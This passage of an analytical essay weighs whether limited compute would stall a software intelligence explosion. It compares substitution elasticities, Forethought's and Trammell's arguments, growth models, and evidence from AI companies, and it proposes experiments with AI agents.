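This result assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need, but they can. If doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the compute for each experiment as well as for each AI researcher, the same chips could run twice as many of both. Research effort would then double whatever σ is, and the condition would again be φ + λ above 1.

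That escape fails if experiments have to be as large as the newest models. A company that trains more efficiently uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same compute, so it can still run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run 1,000 times as many, but this one-time gain would raise the limit without removing it. To keep raising it, AI would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict the behavior of large ones.

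### Forethought's case against a hard limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that compute probably wouldn't slow an explosion until its late stages. It responds to an Epoch AI post that used the σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing as an example. The post argued that with σ this low, a software-only explosion would stall before algorithms became ten times more efficient.

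The weak-link formula implies a maximum speed for software progress when compute is fixed, even if thinking is unlimited. The table is based on Forethought's figures, converted to σ, and on the assumption that each input starts at half of the total cost.

| σ | Top speed, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
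| 1 | No limit |

Estimates of σ for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought considers a top speed below 10 implausible and doubts anything below 30, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. It concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, about a situation nobody has experienced. Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low top speed.

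Its other arguments are reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of thinking to compute by many orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without accounting for their ability. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the typical one, and their median answer was six times.

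Companies can also invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have, which may be why economists usually find a higher σ over long periods. That can take people decades, but Forethought thinks AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. It adds that an intelligence explosion needs only one route that avoids large experiments, such as better use of existing models.

Forethought says that a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 give similar results until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the weak-link formula, the results differ sooner. With 1,000 times as much cognitive labour, research goes about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1. With 100,000 times as much, it goes about 20 and 316 times as fast. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a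 year without more hardware.

### Inputs that have already changed enormously

If a scarce input could stop AI research, it might have done so already. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, while staff at leading companies grew only 2- to 3-fold a year even in the recent boom. Compute per researcher has therefore grown by orders of magnitude. If σ in raw compute were far below 1, researchers would have become the limit, and nearly all research spending would go to their pay. At the two Chinese companies that publish figures, staff account for only about a quarter of combined spending on research compute and staff.

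This supports the raw-compute estimate but is weaker evidence about frontier-sized experiments. Models grew along with compute, so the number of such experiments per researcher changed much less, and fell instead of rising.

Forethought also answers this by pointing out that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer frontier-sized experiments. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 3-fold, for example, the number of such experiments falls by a third every year. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow, which is good evidence against a σ of zero. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, because their own compute has at times grown faster than the world's.

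In all this history, compute became abundant relative to researchers, while automation would make researchers abundant relative to compute. The weak-link formula uses the same σ for both cases, but nobody has tested whether that holds for AI research.

### A ceiling on parallel work

Even a company with plenty of compute might not be able to use a million AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory with twice the inputs can always make the same product twice. But two research teams that write the same paper add no more to knowledge than one.

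Growth models usually allow for some duplicated work, as λ does above, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement, usually over several rounds.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling, which depends on what he calls parallelisation technology. This covers the tools for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together, such as software that lets teams of AI agents cooperate. If a company can run a million AI researchers but has tools to coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing. What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

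- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers and compute, the usual models hold.
- If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

AI research has a ceiling partly because many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or other technical advances. The other limit is coordination, though AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's notes. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model also share its blind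 spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, so AI could still speed up research if each copy became more intelligent or if developers made the copies more varied.

### Models of recursive self-improvement

Many recent models depend on how many times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates this ratio from growth rates. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion requires a high enough ratio, and it also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. The paper finds the second condition more likely. Both conditions held in 49% of its simulations,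 but it warns against reading that figure as a probability.

The paper leaves out experiment compute, which could change the answer. Tadepalli, who wrote it, uses a different formula in the later post on Anthropic's acceleration, borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This corresponds to a σ of 1. If experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues report for the world's AI chips, research effort grew about 2.7-fold a year, and the ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.91. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling AI labour would then raise effort by 0.55 doublings and efficiency by 0.5, so progress would fizzle out. If better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments at the same rate, efficiency would rise by 0.91 doublings, which is too close to 1 to tell whether progress would fizzle out. Whether efficiency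 gains carry over to experiments therefore matters more here than the exact growth rates.

Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold comes from a similar calculation. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled every year, so 1% more effort brings 1% better algorithms. In past models, one more point on Epoch AI's capability index took about 15% more training compute, and they assume that 15% better algorithms would also add a point. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one.

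The tripling is an estimate from 2024. The paper also cites a newer estimate of 10-fold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if effort still tripled. That is below the 9% gain per point that the paper estimates AI has delivered. But effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again.

They also expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to test, such as making existing code run faster. A spurt of progress could end once AI has made those improvements, if the remaining ones take a lot of compute to test.

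Estimates of algorithmic progress may also overstate how fast algorithms would improve if compute stayed fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run 4 times as efficient. Companies that scaled up after finding the method would get the fourfold gain only because they had more compute.

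Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model. The algorithmic gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company used only 10²⁵ operations with the 2026 algorithms, the 2025 algorithms might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is about a quarter smaller, which would be enough to lower a ratio of 1.07 to about 0.8, though Davidson considers the effect small. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed for this comparison.

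Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. They model METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI model completes half the time. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and their model implies that these growth rates are proportional, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's. They note that their assumption rules out a software-only explosion from the start. Because both trends were steady, the data also can't show which one drives the other.

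### Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic's training runs are smaller than outsiders thought. According to Kaplan, most Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Another user replied that the company's largest models may have used more.

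If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) finds that the company's compute bill has grown about 4-fold a year. The roughly $10 billion it paid in the third quarter would cover about 70 such runs, although much of that money went to serving customers.

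These figures don't show that algorithms improve without compute. Anthropic may need many experiments to find a method that makes one cheap training run possible, and its compute for everything else grew quickly while its algorithms improved. But if its training runs have stayed near this size, Anthropic can probably run many more frontier-sized experiments than it could a few years ago. That would loosen the limit in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version and contradict their assumption of a constant ratio.

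METR's assessment has a similar gap. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Experiment compute remains a possible cause. The estimated speedup also falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

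In Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and research compute makes it twice as fast. So if AI doubled Anthropic's research labour and Anthropic also doubled its compute, AI would account for 46% of the speedup. If compute stayed fixed, research labour would have to grow 3.5-fold to double the pace.

### Varying compute and labour separately

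AI companies have usually expanded staff and compute together, so their history can't show the effect of either alone. In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. No AI company appears to have published an experiment that varies staff and compute independently.

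Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents instead of people, or asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be easy to run, but a doubling is too small a change to reveal much. The table uses the weak-link formula to calculate how much faster research would go with more researchers and the same compute, if researchers and compute each start at half of the total cost.

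| σ | 2 times the researchers | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to the frontier estimate) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 (raw-compute estimate) | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

Every σ from 0.5 to 2.58 gives an answer between 1.33 and 1.47 when the number of researchers doubles, and managers can't guess precisely enough to tell these values of σ apart. The answers differ widely for 100 times as many researchers, but managers have never experienced such a change. A company could test it with AI agents.

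Trammell proposes an experiment that would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient. The researchers would measure progress over a fixed period, note when extra agents start duplicating each other's work, and test whether better coordination tools delay that point.

Researchers could also measure the effect of compute by running each group size of agents twice, once with a fixed amount of compute for experiments and once with an amount that grows with the group. If extra agents help only when compute grows, compute was the limit. If extra agents don't help even with more compute, either the agents couldn't divide the work any further or the problem had few improvements left to find.

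NanoGPT takes little compute to train, so the experiment can't show whether lessons from small models hold for large ones. AI companies could check their own records for how often a method that worked in a small experiment also worked in a full training run. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates compute. If several companies published such figures every year, Whitfill and Wu could replace their constant ratio with data.

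### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past spending by AI companies | How companies changed the mix as compute got cheaper | Whether σ is the same when labour gets cheaper |
| Judgements by AI researchers | Which experiments they think they could shrink or skip | How far unlimited AI help would go |
| Growth models | Which quantities decide the outcome | The values of those quantities |
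| Speed of progress at one company | Whether research has sped up | How much of the gain came from extra compute |
| Experiments with AI agents | σ and the limits of parallel work on small models | Whether the results hold at the frontier |

The closest thing to a full-scale test would be to observe a company that lost most of its experiment compute but kept its staff and its automated researchers. If its algorithms continued to improve at the same pace, compute had not been limiting its progress.
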